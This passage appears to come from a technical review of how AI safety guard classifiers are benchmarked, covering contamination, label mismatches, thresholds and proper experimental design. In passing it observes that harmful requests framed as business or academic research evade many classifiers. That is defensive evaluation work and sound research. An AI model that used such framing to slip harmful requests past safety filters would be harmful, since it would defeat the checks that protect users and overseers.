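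| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Gap | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 50% | 48% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 59% | 50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 33% | 25% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 83% | 44% |
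| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 49% | 19% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 85% | 38% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91% | 30% |

The accuracy gaps are misleading because the two sets contain different shares of harmful prompts. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 are harmful, so accuracy on them is close to recall. The public set has many more benign prompts, but its exact make-up is unclear because Young gives a total of 1,445 prompts for the study, while the listed sources add up to 1,545. The 100 prompts missing from Young's total are probably the benign ones from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful requests with benign counterparts, since the published accuracies are consistent with a public set of 800 harmful and 500 benign prompts.

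With those numbers, a model that flags nothing has an accuracy of 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of 32 points that has nothing to do with contamination. The tenth model, a community version of Llama Guard, comes close to this, with only 4.5% of all harmful prompts flagged and a gap of about 31 points. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy falls by 26 points, but its estimated recall falls by only about 3. Qwen3Guard's estimated recall falls by about 61 points, more than its accuracy does. Young puts the margin of error for the new prompts at about 8 points, so chance can't explain a drop of that size.

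The failure is real, but its cause is uncertain because the new prompts also differ in kind from the public ones. The harmful public prompts are mostly known jailbreaks and blunt requests. More than half of the new ones present a request as business or academic research, which makes the intent harder to recognise. A classifier could therefore miss them even if it had never trained on any public test items.

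Some of the new prompts may not be harmful under a guard model's own policy. The 135 that Young expects a model to flag include ten about mental health crises and ten borderline questions, some of which ask for ordinary safety information. The annotators agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but Qwen3Guard's developers might label the prompts differently. These 20 prompts can't account for the whole drop. Even if Qwen3Guard flagged none of them, its recall on the other 115 is only about 35%.

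Young acknowledges that the gap doesn't prove contamination, and the study didn't examine any training data. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing Qwen3Guard on new blunt requests and on published ones rewritten as business enquiries. If it caught the new requests and missed the rewritten ones, framing would be the likely cause. Poor recall on the new requests would suggest contamination.

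Young also suggests, without evidence, that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B has the smallest gap because its training data was more diverse. The model classified 56% of the public prompts correctly, less than the 62% it would have got by flagging everything, so it had little accuracy to lose. It also answered about 11% of prompts like a chatbot instead of classifying them. The accuracy of IBM's other model in the study, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, fell by 38 points.

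### A perfect score and a zero

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) tested the detector protectai-v2 on 50 prompts written by a language model and on the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench. The detector's F1 was 1.000 on the first set and 0.000 on the second. They attribute the difference to memorisation, since the 50 prompts overlap with public data and the JailbreakBench prompts were new to the detector.

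However, the two sets test different tasks. The harmful prompts among the 50 are prompt injections and jailbreaks, while JailbreakBench's are plain requests for harmful content. We would expect these results from a detector built to recognise injections and jailbreaks. Prompt Guard 2 showed the same pattern less strongly in Fomin's tests, catching every password-extraction attack but missing most harmful requests. Testing protectai-v2 on new injections would be a much better check for memorisation.

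The score of 0.000 is also weak evidence of how well the detector ranks prompts. Neves and colleagues describe it as the highest F1 over a range of thresholds, but half of the prompts in JailbreakBench are harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag every prompt would give an F1 of 0.667. Their range evidently didn't go that low. The detector's AUC was 0.600, which is poor but better than chance.

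The paper's own detector, GuardNet, had an F1 of 0.714 on JailbreakBench, not much better than the 0.667 it would get by flagging every prompt. It wrongly flagged 53% of the benign prompts. One earlier version scored exactly 0.667.

Neves and colleagues conclude that varied sources of attacks matter more than model size. GuardNet's first version had an F1 of 0.46 on an unseen dataset, and training on more datasets raised it to 0.87. When licensing problems forced the researchers to drop some sources from a later version, F1 fell by about 0.16, and longer training recovered only 0.02 of that.

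These results are consistent with a benefit from diversity, but each change also altered the amount of training data. When the researchers added four varied sources of attacks, the best F1 on their 50 prompts fell from 0.87 to 0.74, though on a test that small, a few prompts could produce a difference of this size. The claim about model size has less support, because two general-purpose language models more than 150 times as large as GuardNet scored 0.81 and 0.83 on JailbreakBench.

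### Benchmarks with different labels

*CourtGuard* (2026) compared the labels in several benchmarks with a single policy and found systematic mismatches. Some benchmarks label the prompt alone, some label the prompt together with the answer, and some measure whether an attack succeeded rather than whether a text breaks a content policy.

Labels also depend on the choice of cutoff. Kumar and colleagues count a prompt in RTP-LX as unsafe if its toxicity score is above 1, and a higher cutoff would label some of those prompts safe. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tests content moderators on about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, keeps each benchmark's own labels instead of fitting them to one policy.

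Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, relabelled 32,460 items from nine datasets under a single list of 15 harm categories. Three language models from different companies judged each item. All three agreed on both the safety label and the categories for 20,133 items, and human annotators decided the other 12,327 (38%). That share overstates the disagreement about safety, because the models could agree that a text was unsafe but choose different categories.

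Relabelling lets researchers test classifiers on new sources without changing the definition of harm. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned several guard models on seven of nine datasets and held out the other two, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation benchmark.

| Fine-tuned model | F1, same sources | F1, held-out sources | Accuracy, same sources | Accuracy, held-out sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.3 | 36.9 | 89.0% | 81.5% |
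| Qwen3Guard-4B | 91.4 | 46.4 | 89.2% | 83.1% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 90.9 | 65.6 | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 90.5 | 66.1 | 88.2% | 84.8% |

F1 fell partly because unsafe items are much rarer in the held-out sources. But F1 and accuracy together imply that the larger Qwen3Guard caught more than 80% of unsafe items from familiar sources and at most about 35% from the held-out ones. Since all the labels follow the same policy, conflicting definitions of "unsafe" are an unlikely explanation. Text from a new source was evidently harder for this model even after it had been trained on seven others.

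LlamaGuard3-8B, trained on the same data, caught at least 62% of the unsafe held-out items. Part of its advantage comes from flagging more items, since its extra false alarms amount to about 6% of all held-out items. Still, the gap between the two models, with identical training data, is larger than the change in average score from any of the earlier ablations with natural data. A study of training data therefore needs to repeat its comparison on several base models.

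Random labelling errors matter too, especially on benchmarks with few unsafe items. Suppose 7% of 1,000 prompts are unsafe, as in ToxicChat, and annotators mislabel 2% of all prompts at random. About 19 safe prompts would then be labelled unsafe, and one or two unsafe prompts would be labelled safe. A perfect classifier would get an F1 of only 87%. If 44% of the prompts were unsafe, as in the WildGuardMix test set, it would get 98% with the same rate of labelling errors.

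### Thresholds, prompts and current scores

Even on the same items, scores depend on how researchers run the classifier. GuardNet's F1 on its own 50 prompts was 0.77 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65. *FanarGuard* (2025) reports results for its Arabic and English classifier at both a fixed threshold and one tuned for each model, so readers can see how much the tuning contributes. The instructions given to a guard model can affect scores even more. When Young tried seven versions, ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one point.

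Oblakov and colleagues ran their own model on the same 945 Russian responses with two versions of their test software. F1 was 0.756 with one and 0.671 with the other. The lower score reflects 15 more false alarms and one more miss. These 16 errors changed F1 so much because only 6.5% of the responses were harmful. Most of the gains in the earlier ablations are smaller than this 8.5-point difference.

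The documentation page *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, from the software company Mozilla.ai, treats two scores as comparable only if they share the same dataset version, labels, metric, threshold rule and test software. It also marks a score as contaminated if the classifier was trained on the benchmark. Mozilla.ai's page on one of NVIDIA's guard models, *Nemotron Content Safety*, marks the model's F1 of 0.85 on Aegis as contaminated. The model has an F1 of 0.89 on WildGuardMix, but it wrongly flags 26% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 67% of those in OR-Bench, two benchmarks that check for needless refusals.

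Two comparisons test many current guard models under a common procedure. One is *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. Artificial Analysis made it in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own models are among those tested, but describes the analysis as independent. Each model classified 7,232 prompts from the WildGuardMix test set, ToxicChat and XSTest, and its headline score is the average of its F1 scores on the three datasets.

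Artificial Analysis also reports recall and the share of safe prompts that each model allows, so readers can tell missed harm from false alarms. It wrote the policies for several models that need a written one. It doesn't describe checking whether the models were trained on these datasets, and at least WildGuard has an obvious advantage on the test set its developers built.

In the other comparison, Oblakov and colleagues tested 35 guard models, including their own. Here are some of their results from September 2026. The injection test contains only attacks, so its column gives recall.

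| Model | Aegis 2.0 prompts, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 | English injections, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard v3, 8B | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Shieldstral, 3B | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| PolyGuard, 0.5B | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro, 0.6B | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

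A different model leads in each column. NVIDIA's model leads on Aegis 2.0 by only 0.01. Its training data comes partly from that dataset and overlaps with the test items, so without the overlap it might not be first. PolyGuard trained on hundreds of thousands of natural conversations, yet its smallest version is well behind several other models on ToxicChat's real messages. This comparison can't isolate the effect of its training data, because the models also differ in size, policy and threshold.

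The choice of benchmarks affects the ranking too. HiveTraceGuard-Pro ranks third overall when the average includes three test sets its developers built, and fifth without them.

### Requirements for a sound test of diversity

A sound test would train the same classifier on one, two, four and eight sources while keeping the total number of examples constant. If the total were 40,000, the eight-source training set would contain 5,000 examples from each source. The share of unsafe examples would also stay the same, and each source would supply both safe and unsafe text. Annotators would label everything under a single policy, so that adding a source doesn't also change the definition of harm.

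PolyGuard's comparison relied on single training runs and scored one test group only on recall, so small gains could be due to chance or to a greater tendency to flag. A more reliable comparison would repeat each training run with several random seeds. It would also test several selections of sources, because the eight-source set might do better only because it contains one especially useful dataset.

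The researchers would compare recall at the same false positive rate, such as 1%, on safe text from each test source to rule out the second explanation. They would also report both error rates at a threshold chosen beforehand on familiar text. The test sets would have to be large. An observed recall of 80% on 1,000 unsafe items has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and a false positive rate of 1% on 2,000 safe items means only 20 false alarms.

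Finally, the researchers would choose the test sources before training anything and check them for overlap, including translations and paraphrases. Oblakov and colleagues did part of this by reserving one of their four internal test sets until their model was final. The other three had influenced decisions during development. The reserved set has only 156 prompts, all attacks. A test of diversity would need several reserved sources, some close to the training data and some far from it, each with enough safe and unsafe text to measure both false positives and false negatives.
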